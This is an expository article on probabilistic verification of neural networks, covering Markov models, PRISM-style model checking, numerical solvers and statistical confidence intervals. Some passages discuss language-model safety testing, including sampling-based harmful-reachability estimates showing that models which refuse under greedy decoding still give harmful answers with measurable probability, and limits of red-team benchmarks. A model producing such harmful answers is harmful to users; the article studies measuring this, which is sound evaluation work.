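# Exact probabilistic verification and simulation-based checking of neural network behaviour

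## What does it mean to give a neural network a probability of failure?

Probabilistic verification is the branch of computer science that deals with how likely a system is to do something. It grew out of formal verification, in which an engineer writes a mathematical model of a system and a program checks whether the model satisfies a stated property, such as "no two processes ever hold the same lock". Some systems cannot satisfy a property that strict, because messages get lost and components break. For these systems, the useful property involves a probability. A typical example is the probability that an airbag fails to deploy on demand, which comes from the tutorial *Automated Verification Techniques for Probabilistic Systems* by Forejt, Kwiatkowska and colleagues.

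It is usually impossible to prove that a neural network will never cause harm, because a network that steers a vehicle faces unpredictable road conditions and a language model draws its words at random. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of software agents built on language models, therefore recommends stating safety as a probability of violation below some small limit. The appropriate limit depends on how the system is used. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, point out that large-scale deployment can make low-probability events near certain. If one query in ten million goes wrong, a service that answers a hundred million queries a day will average ten daily failures.

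### States, actions and policies

The basic model is the Markov chain, a system that moves between states at random, with probabilities that depend only on the current state. For example, a robot crossing a room reaches the goal from the state "clear" with probability 0.9 and drifts to "near hazard" with probability 0.1. From "near hazard" it crashes with probability 0.01 and returns to "clear" with probability 0.99. "Goal" and "crash" are final, so a run that enters either stays there. The probability of a path is the product of the probabilities of its steps, so the path from "clear" to "near hazard", back to "clear" and on to the goal has probability 0.1 × 0.99 × 0.9, or about 0.089.

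A Markov decision process (MDP) adds decisions to a Markov chain. In each state, an agent chooses an action, which determines the probability of each possible next state. *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2022) gives the example of a robot on a grid that can choose in one square between going east and going southeast. The model assigns no probability to this choice, but if the robot chooses east, it moves with probability 0.6 and stays put with probability 0.4.

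A policy, also called a strategy, scheduler or adversary, is the rule that picks the action in each state. Here the policy is a neural network that takes a description of the state as input and returns a probability for each action. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual practice, in which the agent takes the action with the highest probability. The agent could also draw an action at random according to those probabilities.

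Once the policy has fixed every choice, only chance remains, and the MDP has become a Markov chain again. This is the induced Markov chain. For a policy that looks only at the current state, its transition probabilities are

P(s, s′) = Σₐ π(a | s) · δ(s′ | s, a)

The probability of moving from state s to state s′ is the sum, over all actions a, of the probability π that the policy picks a times the probability δ that a leads to s′. Forejt and colleagues give the example of a machine that can attempt a task in two ways. The safe procedure succeeds with probability 0.3 and otherwise restarts, while the risky one succeeds with probability 0.5 and otherwise fails. If the policy picks "safe" with probability 0.6 and "risky" with probability 0.4, the first attempt succeeds with probability 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.38, fails with probability 0.2 and restarts with probability 0.42.

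Gros, Hermanns and colleagues (2022) apply this construction to trained networks in *Analyzing neural network behavior through deep statistical model checking*. Their test problem is Racetrack, a game in which a vehicle must reach a goal on a discrete map without hitting a wall, and each attempt to accelerate or brake may fail to take effect. The analyst only needs to be able to give the network a state and read off its action, so someone else can have trained it. The numbers in an induced chain, like the robot's 0.1 and 0.01, describe the network and its surroundings together, so retraining the network or changing the floor changes them.

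The quantity of interest is usually a reachability probability, the probability that a run ever enters a given set of states. Model checkers take such properties in probabilistic computation tree logic, or PCTL. An example in the notation of PRISM, a widely used model checker, is

`P<0.01 [ F "crash" ]`

which reads aloud as "the probability that the run eventually enters a state labelled 'crash' is less than 0.01". The letter F stands for "eventually" (or "future"), and writing `F<=20` instead would count only crashes within the first twenty steps. Replacing the limit with a question mark, as in `P=? [ F "crash" ]`, makes PRISM return the probability itself. For the robot the question is then: starting from "clear", what is the chance that it ever crashes? A run can pass near the hazard any number of times before it ends, so no single path gives the answer.

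The same formula means something stronger when nobody has fixed a policy. According to *The P operator*, a page of PRISM's manual, the limit must then hold under every possible policy, and the user can request the minimum or maximum probability over all of them. The maximum failure probability measures how badly any controller could do in that environment, and it can be far higher than the probability for the network an engineer plans to install.

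PCTL extends naturally to software agents. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* gives the sample property that the probability of an agent accessing data without prior authentication is less than 0.01. But none of the studies in the survey had applied PRISM-style checking of PCTL properties to language-model agents' plans.

### Three places where the chance can come from

"This network fails with probability 0.001" is an incomplete sentence. Somebody has to say what was random.

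The randomness may come from the environment. In Racetrack, the trained network always chooses the same action in the same state, and the only randomness is in whether the vehicle carries out that action. The probability of failure is then how often this fixed controller crashes in that environment.

The probability may come from the network's own sampling. *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) computes upper limits on the probability that a policy that chooses randomly among the available actions leads the agent to an unsafe state. A language model also samples each next word, so one can repeat the same prompt and measure how often it produces a bad answer. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, sends each prompt between 20 and 100 times at each setting, and treats the failure probability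 as a property of a particular model, prompt and temperature (which controls how random the sampling is).

Or it may be the input. Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2024), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, study networks with no randomness inside them at all. The input x follows a stated probability distribution, and the target is the probability that the network's output for x is unsafe. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, set up the same problem for small language models that always output their top-ranked token. They write it as

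Pr[C(M(x)) = 1], with x drawn from D

where D is the distribution of inputs, M the model and C a test that returns 1 for the behaviour in question. The answer is only as meaningful as D. Wu and Hilton stress that inputs which are very rare under one distribution can become common under another, above all when an attacker picks them.

Mixing up the last two sources can be seriously misleading. Suppose two models each fail on 0.1% of all queries. One fails with probability 0.001 on every prompt. The other always fails on one prompt in a thousand and never fails on the rest, so a user who finds one of those prompts can make it fail at will. Spieker, Gross and Gotlieb (2026) keep these two sources separate in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models*. They compute the probability of satisfying the requirement for each input, then report what fraction of inputs reaches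 a given probability.

Broadwater's main figures show why this helps. Pooled over all prompts in the calibration experiment, the failure rate was about 5.5% at temperature 0, 6.8% at 0.7 and 7.6% at 1.0. Broadwater takes the 5.5% rate as a sign that unsafe behaviour is non-deterministic even at the most conservative setting. That may be right, but the pooled rate alone doesn't establish it, because a model that always gave the same answer to a given prompt, and failed on 5.5% of the prompts, would have the same rate.

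### A language model as a Markov chain

A language model can be described as a Markov chain, in which the probability of each next state depends only on the current state. Because the model's next token (a word or piece of a word) depends on all the text before it, we define the state as the prompt plus all the text generated so far. Each new token then moves the chain to a state that is one token longer.

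The probability of a whole answer follows directly. If y₁, y₂, …, yₙ are its tokens and x is the prompt, then

p(y₁…yₙ | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · p(yₙ | x, y₁…yₙ₋₁)

This is the product rule for a path through a Markov chain. *Large Language Models* (2026), a mathematical treatment of the subject, bases next-token prediction on the same factorisation.

Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues (2024) proved in *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* that a model is equivalent to a finite Markov chain if it produces text token by token from a finite vocabulary and reads at most a fixed number of tokens, its context window. When the window is full, the oldest token drops out as the new one enters. Their toy model, with two tokens and a window of three, has 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 states, few enough to write out the full table of transitions. For GPT-3, they count around 10⁹⁶³² transitions with non-zero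 probability, far too many for any computer to list.

We also need to define failure, which we can do with an oracle, a program that decides whether a finished output counts as a violation. The oracle might be a list of forbidden strings, a trained classifier or another language model acting as judge. *Refusal Is Not Robustness* (Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues, 2026) defines the harmful reachability of a prompt as the total probability of all continuations, up to a chosen length, that the oracle labels harmful. Suppose a model begins its reply to a dangerous request with "Sure" with probability 0.2 and with "Sorry" with probability 0.8. If replies that begin with "Sure" are harmful half the time and those that begin with "Sorry" are harmful 1% of the time, the harmful reachability is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.108.

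A tester who always takes the most likely token would see "Sorry", probably followed by a refusal, and might record a failure rate of zero. Kapoor and colleagues found this pattern in four open models, which gave no harmful answers to 100 harmful requests when decoded this way. Yet the probability they found for harmful answers ranged from 0.004 for two Qwen models to 0.211 for a Mistral model. They explored only the more likely continuations, so the true probabilities may be higher.

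A network's probability of failure is meaningful only at a fixed temperature. At each step, the software divides the network's raw scores by the temperature before turning them into probabilities. A high temperature makes the probabilities more even, while a temperature near zero puts almost all the probability on the highest-scoring option. The same network therefore gives a different Markov chain at each temperature, and a probability of failure measured at one temperature is a poor guide to the probability at another.

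Real services also depart a little from the mathematics. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* notes that commercial models can give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature 0, where the output should in theory never change. The largest cause, according to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), is that servers process requests from different users together in batches of varying size. The batch size changes the order in which the hardware adds numbers, which changes the rounding.

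### Three approaches and three kinds of answer

Numerical model checking builds all the states the system can reach and computes the probability from equations that link them. PRISM and Storm work this way. Their main obstacle is state-space explosion, the exponential growth in the number of states as a model gains variables or steps.

Statistical model checking simulates many runs and counts how many fail. Gros and colleagues explain that the method's memory use does not depend on the size of the state space, and that it works even on infinite models. It is less suited to rare failures, because estimating their probability accurately can require an enormous number of runs.

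Abstract interpretation analyses the program or network on whole sets of values at once. For example, it can take a box of inputs and compute limits that the outputs cannot exceed. If all outputs within those limits are safe, all the probability in the box counts as safe. If the limits are too loose to decide, the verifier can split the box and analyse each piece separately.

The results of these methods can look alike but mean different things. A point estimate is a single best guess, such as the fraction of simulated runs that crashed. On its own, it does not show how large its error might be. Wu and Hilton observe that when the true probability is far below one in n, a sample of n will almost always contain no failures, so an estimate of zero cannot distinguish 10⁻¹⁰ from 10⁻²⁰.

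The confidence level of an interval describes the procedure that produced it. If an analyst repeated a 95% procedure many times, at least 95% of the resulting intervals would contain the true value, though any particular one may miss it. *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2024) calls a statistical method "sound" if it meets this guarantee whatever the true probability is, and shows that many existing tools do not.

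A sound bound, by contrast, is an interval certain to contain the true probability of failure for the model analysed. Suppose a verifier has followed a language model's more likely continuations until they account for 95% of the probability, and the oracle has labelled continuations with a total probability of 0.10 as harmful. The remaining 0.05, called unresolved mass, belongs to outputs the verifier has not yet classified. Even if all of these were harmful, the total would be 0.15, so the true value lies between 0.10 and 0.15, with no sampling error. Spieker and colleagues build their intervals on this principle.

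Boetius and colleagues argue that high-risk applications should prefer bounds that are certain to hold over confidence intervals. That is reasonable when the bounds are tight, but a narrow confidence interval is far more useful than a sound but trivial bound such as "between 0 and 1". The certainty also applies only to the model. If the real robot crashes from "near hazard" twice as often as the assumed 0.01, a bound can be correct for the four-state chain and still exclude the robot's actual crash rate.

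## How does a numerical model checker compute that probability, and how exact is it?

A numerical model checker writes one equation for each state of the system and solves the equations together. Besides PRISM and Storm, tools of this kind include mcsta, part of the Modest Toolset. Users can run Storm from Python, and *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) shows how to write a model in Python, check it and extract a policy.

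### From a model to equations

The user describes the system as a set of variables, their starting values and rules for how they change. The tool turns this description into an explicit list of states. It starts from the initial state, applies every rule that fits, adds any new states to the list and repeats this for each new state until it finds no more.

It then looks for states from which the probability of a crash is exactly 0 or 1, which depends only on which transitions exist, not on how likely they are. If no path leads from a state to a crash, the probability is 0. If a crash stays reachable however the run unfolds, the probability is 1, because the run keeps having chances to crash until it does.

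This step also prevents wrong answers. Suppose the robot from the previous section could break down safely and stay forever in a state called "stuck". The equation for that state would be z = z, which every number satisfies, although the right answer is 0. Once the tool has set the probabilities of such states to 0, the equations for a Markov chain have only one solution.

Each remaining state gets an equation. The probability of crashing from a state is the average of the probabilities from its possible next states, weighted by how likely each one is. Let x be the robot's probability of ever crashing from "clear", and y its probability from "near hazard". Then

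x = 0.1y

y = 0.01 + 0.99x

The coefficients are the robot's transition probabilities. Substituting the second equation into the first gives x = 0.001 + 0.099x, so x = 1/901, or about 0.00111. This is the total probability of infinitely many paths.

In an MDP, the equation for a state also has to choose an action. For the highest probability any policy could produce, it is

V(s) = maxₐ Σₛ′ δ(s′ | s, a) · V(s′)

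and for the lowest, a minimum replaces the maximum. Suppose the robot near the hazard could also creep away slowly, with a crash probability of only 0.002. The maximum would still be 1/901, but the minimum would fall to 1/4501. When a neural policy has already fixed every action, the maximum disappears and ordinary linear equations remain.

### Value iteration

Substitution works well for two equations but badly for millions, because eliminating one state ties its neighbours together and the remaining equations grow longer. Most tools use value iteration instead. They set every unknown probability to 0, put these values into the right-hand sides, and use the results as the next set of values. For the robot, the first rounds are:

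| Round | x, from "clear" | y, from "near hazard" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.01099 |
| 4 | 0.001099 | 0.01099 |
| 5 | 0.001099 | 0.011088 |
| 6 | 0.0011088 | 0.011088 |

The values after n rounds are the probabilities of crashing within n steps, so a question with a step limit, such as `F<=20`, takes only 20 rounds to answer. Without a limit, the values keep rising towards 1/901 and 10/901 but never reach them.

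The two main alternatives are policy iteration and linear programming. Policy iteration picks a policy, solves the resulting Markov chain, improves the policy and repeats. Linear programming passes all the equations to a general-purpose optimiser. It is the only one of these methods known to avoid exponential running time in the worst case, but it is usually slower in practice. *The Revised Practitioner's Guide to MDP Model Checking Algorithms* (Hartmanns, Junges and colleagues, 2026) compared the methods on 80 benchmark problems with a limit of 15 minutes each. Storm's value iteration solved 74 correctly, while the best linear-programming solver, Gurobi, solved 47.

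### Stopping too early

People often call numerical results "exact" because they involve no sampling. The tool may have solved the equations in fractions and returned 1/901, or it may have returned a narrow interval certain to contain 1/901. But it may only have run until the values almost stopped changing, in which case the result can be badly wrong.

Value iteration traditionally stops when no value changes by more than a chosen tolerance, such as 10⁻⁶. Suppose a machine crashes in each step with probability 10⁻⁷, finishes safely with probability 10⁻⁷, and otherwise tries again. Crashing and finishing are equally likely, so the probability that it ever crashes is 0.5. But the first round of value iteration only raises the estimate from 0 to 10⁻⁷. This change is below the tolerance, so the tool stops and reports 10⁻⁷, which is five million times too small.

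A relative tolerance, which compares the change with the current value, doesn't solve the problem. With a tolerance of 10⁻⁶, the tool would run for about 900,000 rounds and stop at roughly 0.083. Both rules measure how fast the values are changing, which is a poor indicator of how far they are from the correct probability.

For years, no reliable stopping rule was known even for reachability, and every implementation relied on a best effort without guarantees, according to *Correct Approximation of Stationary Distributions* (2023). In tests by Hartmanns and colleagues, ordinary value iteration gave 5 wrong answers out of 80 in Storm and 7 in mcsta, counting an answer as wrong if it was off by more than 0.1% of the true value. They deliberately included difficult models, so an ordinary user should see fewer errors, but the user can't tell from the output which answers are wrong.

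### Closing in from both sides

To fix this, the tool can also compute an upper limit. In interval iteration, which Haddad and Monmege published in 2014, a second set of values starts at 1 in every state except those already known to be safe, and comes down. For the robot's x, the two sets give an interval from 0.001 to 0.1 after two rounds, from 0.001099 to 0.0109 after four, and from 0.0011098 to 0.0012058 after eight. The tool stops when the gap is smaller than the tolerance. The true value always lies between the two limits, so the error cannot be larger than the gap.

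How long this takes depends on how quickly runs come to an end. Kohlen, Schäffeler and colleagues (2025), in *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs*, prove that the gap is at most ε after

n = I · ⌈ln ε / ln(1 − η^I)⌉

rounds. Here η is the smallest transition probability in the model, and I is a number of steps within which a run can end from any state, whatever the policy does. In every block of I steps, the run ends with probability at least η^I. The probability that it is still going therefore shrinks by a factor of at least 1 − η^I per block, and the gap can be no larger than that probability.

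This limit is usually much higher than necessary. For the robot, with η = 0.01, I = 1 and ε = 10⁻⁶, it is 1,375 rounds, though 12 are enough. But the machine that almost always tries again does need about 69 million rounds. Interval iteration would compute its answer correctly, but that many rounds on a large model would take too long to be practical.

If a policy in an MDP can move back and forth between two safe states forever, the upper values of both can stay at 1, because each is computed from the other. Tools avoid this by first merging such groups of states, called end components, into single states.

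Two newer methods try to reach a guaranteed answer faster. *Sound Value Iteration* (Quatmann and Katoen, 2018) also computes the probability that a run is still undecided after k steps. On the machine above, one step is enough. After that step, the machine has crashed with probability 10⁻⁷ and is undecided with probability 1 − 2 · 10⁻⁷. An undecided machine is back where it started, so its probability of eventually crashing, V, is the same as at the start. Solving V = 10⁻⁷ + (1 − 2 · 10⁻⁷)V gives V = 0.5. In larger models, undecided runs are spread over many states, so the method has to use the lowest and highest values these states could have.

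Hartmanns and Kaminski (2019), in *Optimistic Value Iteration*, run ordinary value iteration first, guess an upper limit slightly above the result, and then try to prove the guess correct by applying one more round to the guessed values. If none of them rises, they are a valid upper limit. For the robot, the guess x = 0.00112 and y = 0.0112 passes, since the next round gives 0.00112 and about 0.01111. The guess x = 0.0011 and y = 0.011 fails, because y rises to 0.01109.

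In Storm, none of these three methods gave a wrong answer on the 80 benchmarks, and interval iteration and optimistic value iteration each solved 77. In mcsta, optimistic value iteration gave 2 wrong answers, interval iteration gave 12 and sound value iteration gave 13. Hartmanns and colleagues suspect that at least some of these errors came from bugs in mcsta's code for merging end components, which a proof that the method is sound doesn't rule out.

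### Rounding errors and exact fractions

Computers normally store probabilities as floating-point numbers, which keep about 16 significant digits and round off the rest. These small errors can build up over millions of operations, and an interval that is supposed to be guaranteed to contain the true value may miss it. Hartmanns (2021), in *Correct Probabilistic Model Checking with Floating-Point Arithmetic*, prevents this by using modern processors' ability to round results either up or down. The program rounds every lower limit down and every upper limit up, so rounding can widen the interval but can't make it exclude the true value.

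Policy iteration and linear programming are exact in theory, but their implementations usually rely on floating-point numbers too. Hartmanns and colleagues designed a small game to expose this. The player starts between two chains of n states, one leading to a win and the other to a loss. Each step along a chain sends the player back to the start with probability 1/2. Instead of stepping, the player can jump to the end, with even odds of winning and losing. The best policy wins with probability 2/3 and the worst with probability 1/3. However, the best policy's advantage over jumping comes from the far ends of the chains, and the player has a probability of only about 2⁻ⁿ of reaching one without being sent back.

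With n = 20, the game has about 40 states. Ordinary value iteration in both tools gave a maximum of 0.500 instead of 2/3 and a minimum of 0.247 instead of 1/3. Storm's policy iteration was correct up to n = 20 and wrong beyond that. All nine floating-point linear-programming solvers also failed as n grew, the first above n = 18 and the last above n = 34. Stricter settings raised the n at which failures began but did not prevent them. With Gurobi's strictest tolerance, the results were correct up to n = 28.

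Calculating with exact fractions avoids the problem, and Storm's exact mode solved the game correctly. It is slower, though, because the fractions can grow very long during the calculation. An exact variant of value iteration finished only 25 of the 80 benchmarks within the time limit. Exact policy iteration finished 50 when it split the model into groups of connected states and solved them one after another. The slowdown may be acceptable for a small or moderately sized model.

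### Machine-checked model checkers

One way to guard against errors in the program itself is to prove it correct. Kohlen and colleagues did this for interval iteration using Isabelle/HOL, software that checks every step of a mathematical proof. Their proof extends from the definition of an MDP to low-level code with controlled rounding. It shows that the two numbers the code returns for each state enclose the true minimum or maximum probability.

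They built the code into mcsta and tested it on 49 problems with between a million and 100 million states. The verified code was about as fast as the unverified versions. The interval shrank to less than 10⁻⁶ in every test, but the proof for the floating-point code guarantees only that the interval is correct, not that it becomes narrow.

The proof also covers only the solver. The code that reads the model, lists its states and merges end components remains unverified, as does a short piece that converts the model's fractions into floating-point numbers. This matters because mcsta's earlier wrong answers may have come from merging end components, a step Kohlen and colleagues plan to verify next. They also discuss an alternative in which a small verified program checks each result from an ordinary solver. Programmers could then keep improving the solver without redoing the proof.

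### What makes a problem expensive

Extra precision usually takes little extra computation, which makes numerical methods attractive for rare failures. Suppose the robot crashed from "near hazard" with probability 10⁻⁸ instead of 0.01. Its overall crash probability would be about 1.1 · 10⁻⁹, and a tester would see one crash in 900 million trips on average. Interval iteration needs 11 rounds to compute the original robot's crash probability to within a thousandth of its value, and 23 rounds to do the same for the safer robot. The user has to ask for relative precision, because an absolute tolerance of 10⁻⁶ would allow an answer of 0.

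Younes, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, in *Numerical vs. Statistical Probabilistic Model Checking*, found the same for continuous-time systems with a deadline. The number of rounds grows very slowly as the permitted error shrinks, and they conclude that higher accuracy takes almost no extra computation. A model can be slow to solve when its runs last a very long time. The machine that almost always tries again takes five million steps on average to finish, even though a crash, with probability 0.5, is not rare.

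The time and memory needed depend mainly on the size of the model, because each round goes through every transition and the tool has to keep all of them in memory. With Kohlen and colleagues' data layout, a Markov chain with three transitions per state takes roughly 100 bytes per state, so 100 million states need about 10 gigabytes. Their tests, on a computer with 128 gigabytes of memory, all finished within ten minutes, not counting the time to build the model. Models of this size are therefore practical on a single good machine.

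Models easily exceed that size. A robot on a 20-by-20 grid has 400 possible positions. Each moving obstacle multiplies the number of states by 400, so three obstacles lead to 25.6 billion states and about 2.6 terabytes of data. This growth is called state-space explosion. Kwiatkowska and colleagues note that the complexity of model checking is polynomial in the size of the MDP, but the MDP grows exponentially with the number of objects in it.

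One response is to store the model more compactly. PRISM can do this with decision diagrams, which are graphs where each node tests one bit of the state and the result determines the next node, until the path ends in a number. PRISM stores identical parts of the graph only once. For example, a system of 50 components, each working or broken, has about 10¹⁵ states. If the system fails only when all 50 are broken, a chain of 50 tests is enough to determine whether any given state is a failure.

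A model's rules often have this kind of regular structure, but the computed probabilities have it much less often. If nearly every state has a different crash probability, the diagram contains few repeated parts that can be stored once and shared. Younes and colleagues report that calculations are nearly always faster with conventional storage than with a pure diagram. They use PRISM's compromise, which keeps the transitions in a diagram-like structure and the probabilities in an ordinary array. It can handle larger systems than conventional storage, but the array still takes eight bytes per state, or 80 gigabytes for ten billion states.

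Another option is to merge states that behave identically, but Hartmanns and colleagues found that for almost all of their benchmarks, finding these states took more time than merging them saved. mcsta also has a simpler reduction, which removes states that are certain to lead to some other state. This made many problems considerably faster to solve.

A tool can also build only the part of the model that runs are likely to visit, and give every unexplored state a lower bound of 0 and an upper bound of 1 on its crash probability. The bounds for the initial state remain correct, and *Correct Approximation of Stationary Distributions* describes how a tool can keep working on the most important regions until these bounds are close enough. If a run leaves the explored part with probability 10⁻⁶, the unexplored states can add at most 10⁻⁶ to the crash probability, however many of them there are.

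But this shortcut makes rare failures difficult again. If the true crash probability is 10⁻⁹, an uncertainty of 10⁻⁶ is a thousand times larger than the probability itself. The tool would have to explore until runs leave the known part with a probability well below 10⁻⁹, which may mean building almost the whole model. Simulation avoids building the model. D'Argenio, Hartmanns and colleagues (2025) used it in *Multi-Objective Statistical Model Checking using Lightweight Strategy Sampling* to study trade-offs between several goals in models that were too large for Storm's method for such questions.

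## What do simulated runs guarantee?

A statistical model checker estimates the probability p that the robot crashes by simulating k runs. Each run starts in "clear", draws every next state at random according to the model's probabilities, and stops when the robot reaches the goal or crashes. If f runs end in a crash, the estimate of p is f/k. The runs are independent and each ends in a crash with probability p, so f has a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in k tosses of a biased coin. The model checker uses this distribution to work out how far the estimate may be from p.

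### Estimating a probability

The user chooses a permitted error ε and a permitted chance δ of exceeding it. In 1959, Okamoto proved that the estimate is too high by ε or more with probability at most e^(−2kε²). The same limit applies to estimates that are too low. The two together must not exceed δ, which gives

k ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the formula requires 18,445 runs, regardless of how many states the model has. The number of runs is proportional to 1/ε², so reducing ε to 0.0001 raises it to about 184 million.

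The Okamoto bound is loose for unlikely events. If the robot crashes in 11 of 10,000 runs, the estimate is 0.0011, but the bound gives an error of 0.0136, so the interval runs from 0 to 0.0147. The bound is this loose because it must hold for every p, including p = 0.5, where simulation results vary most.

The Clopper-Pearson interval, from 1934, uses the exact binomial distribution instead. Its upper limit is the value of p at which f or fewer failures would have a probability of δ/2, and its lower limit is the value at which f or more failures would have that probability. For 11 crashes in 10,000 runs, the 95% interval is 0.00055 to 0.00197. Intervals computed this way contain the true value in at least 95% of repetitions, whatever p is. Budde and colleagues calculate that the method needs at most 9,701 runs for an error of 0.01, about half of Okamoto's number. That maximum applies when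 half the runs fail, and far fewer runs are enough when p is near 0 or 1.

### Intervals that miss too often

Many textbooks teach a simpler formula, the Wald interval. For 95% confidence it is

f/k ± 1.96 · √( (f/k)(1 − f/k) / k )

It relies on the central limit theorem, which says that f/k roughly follows a bell curve when k is large. The approximation is poor near 0, because the number of failures cannot be negative and its distribution is lopsided. The formula also estimates the uncertainty from the failures in the sample. If there are none, the interval has zero width and appears to prove that failure is impossible. The interval also has zero width when every run fails and f/k is 1.

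The robot's true crash probability is 1/901, so 1,000 runs contain no crash about 33% of the time. When that happens, the Wald interval excludes the true value. The nominal 95% interval therefore contains the true value only about 67% of the time.

Other intervals derived from the central limit theorem, such as the Wilson interval, do better. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) tested several methods on simulated evaluations of language models and found that, with few questions, only Wilson and Bayesian intervals came close to the stated coverage. Budde and colleagues still classify Wilson as unsound because its coverage is right on average over all values of p but too low for some. An analyst comparing two chatbots may accept that, but it is harder to accept in a safety argument, where p is probably close to 0 and the average over all values is irrelevant.

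Budde and colleagues also checked which methods statistical model checkers use by default. When the user sets the number of runs, five of eight tools used a sound method, though three of the five relied on the Okamoto bound. The unsound ones were PRISM's simulator, FIG and SBIP. When the user sets the permitted error and the tool chooses the number of runs, only two of ten tools used a sound method. These were Plasma Lab and SBIP, both with the Okamoto bound.

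To measure the effect, they ran 44 benchmark problems where the quantity to estimate is an average cost or reward instead of a probability. With 1,000 runs per interval, the standard interval based on the normal distribution contained the true value significantly less often than its nominal 95% on 10 of the 44 problems, and only 90.8% of the time in the worst case. They recommend Clopper-Pearson intervals for probabilities and advise against the Okamoto bound. Their own tool, modes, now follows this advice.

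### When no run fails

A tester of a safe system will often see no failures at all. If the failure probability is p, then n runs in a row are clean with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The one-sided 95% upper limit is the value of p for which this equals 0.05:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

After 1,000 runs without a crash, the upper limit on the crash probability is about 0.003. The robot's actual crash probability is well below that and would still be if it doubled, so this limit doesn't show which of the two rates is the true one.

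The formula also gives the number of failure-free runs needed to rule out a given failure rate. It takes 299 to show that the rate is below one in a hundred, and about 3 million to show that it is below one in a million.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies this reasoning to safety tests of language models. AdvBench, a public benchmark, has 520 prompts. A model that responds harmfully to one prompt in a thousand would pass all 520 about 59% of the time, and a model that fails half as often would pass 77% of the time, so a clean result hardly helps to distinguish them. But 520 prompts are plenty to detect failures as common as one in a hundred. The calculation assumes that the trials are roughly independent. Fifty rewordings of the same request are likely to succeed or fail together, so they provide much less evidence than fifty independent trials.

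### Absolute and relative error

When failures are rare, simulation needs a small relative error, as numerical solution does, because an absolute error of 0.0001 is no use if p is one in a million. The relative error depends on f, the number of failures in the simulated runs. When failures are rare, f typically varies by about √f, so a 95% interval extends above and below the estimate by about 1.96/√f times its value. A relative error of 10% therefore requires about 384 failures. That takes 384/p runs on average, or 346,000 for the robot and 384 million for a probability of one in a million.

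Interval iteration, a numerical model checking method, needed 23 rounds to compute a crash probability of 1.1 · 10⁻⁹ to within a thousandth of its value. Plain simulation would need about 346 billion runs to estimate it to within a tenth of its value. Importance sampling and splitting can greatly reduce the number of runs by making failures more frequent in the simulation.

### Stopping early

A tester plans 3 million runs to show that a system fails less than once in a million. One run fails. With one failure, the Clopper-Pearson upper limit on the failure rate falls to one in a million after about 4.74 million runs, so the tester does another 1.74 million runs, sees no more failures and approves the system.

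Each of these calculations is correct on its own, but the guarantee does not hold when they are combined. A system with a failure probability of exactly one in a million per run has a 5% chance of passing the first stage, and a 2.6% chance of failing once in the first stage and then passing the second. The tester therefore has about a 7.6% chance of wrongly approving it.

Similarly, many tools recompute the interval after every run and stop as soon as it is narrow enough. But the width depends on the estimate, so the tool tends to stop when the estimate happens to be unusually low or high. Even Clopper-Pearson, which UPPAAL SMC uses this way, loses its guarantee. On the 44 benchmark problems, a stopping rule of this kind reduced coverage to 72% in the worst case.

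One remedy is to calculate the number of runs in advance, assuming the worst case. Budde and colleagues also suggest a two-step method, in which the tool allots part of δ to a rough estimate of p and uses that estimate to calculate how many further runs it needs. If the first step shows that p is below 0.01, several hundred runs are enough for an error of 0.01, instead of the 9,701 needed in the worst case.

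A confidence sequence lets the tester check the results at any time. It is a series of intervals, one after each run, and with the stated probability every interval in the series contains the true value. With ordinary intervals, someone who keeps checking forever will, with probability 1, eventually see one that misses the true value. A simple way to build a confidence sequence is to allow an error chance of 2.5% at the first check, 1.25% at the second and so on, so that the total never exceeds 5%. Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, tested more efficient constructions, which take into account that successive intervals share most of their data. The best of them was only a little less precise than an interval for a fixed number of runs.

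### Testing against a limit

Often the user only needs to know whether the probability is below a limit, as in `P<0.01 [ F "crash" ]`. Checking this is a hypothesis test, which can take far fewer runs than estimating the probability.

No finite number of runs can reliably distinguish a probability of 0.01 from one of 0.0099999. The user therefore specifies an indifference region around the limit, say from 0.005 to 0.015, within which either answer is acceptable. The user also sets two error rates, α for the permitted chance of approving a system whose failure probability is 0.015 or more, and β for the permitted chance of rejecting one whose failure probability is 0.005 or less.

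Wald's sequential probability ratio test, from 1945, compares the two ends of the region after every run. If f of the first m runs have failed, it computes

R = (0.005^f · 0.995^(m−f)) / (0.015^f · 0.985^(m−f))

The ratio R is how many times more likely the results are if the failure probability is 0.005 than if it is 0.015. Each clean run raises R by about 1%, and each failure divides it by three. The system passes the test when R reaches (1 − β)/α and fails it when R falls to β/(1 − α). With both error rates, α and β, set to 1%, these thresholds are 99 and 1/99. Because the thresholds are approximate, the actual error rates may be slightly above 1%, but neither can exceed 1.0101%.

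If no run fails, the test accepts the system after 455 runs. Each failure adds about 109 clean runs to the number needed for acceptance. For the robot, the test takes about 520 runs on average, while the Okamoto bound requires 73,778 runs to estimate the probability to within 0.005 at 95% confidence. The test takes longest when the true probability lies inside the indifference region, averaging about 1,900 runs near 0.009. Within that region, the test does not guarantee which answer it will return.

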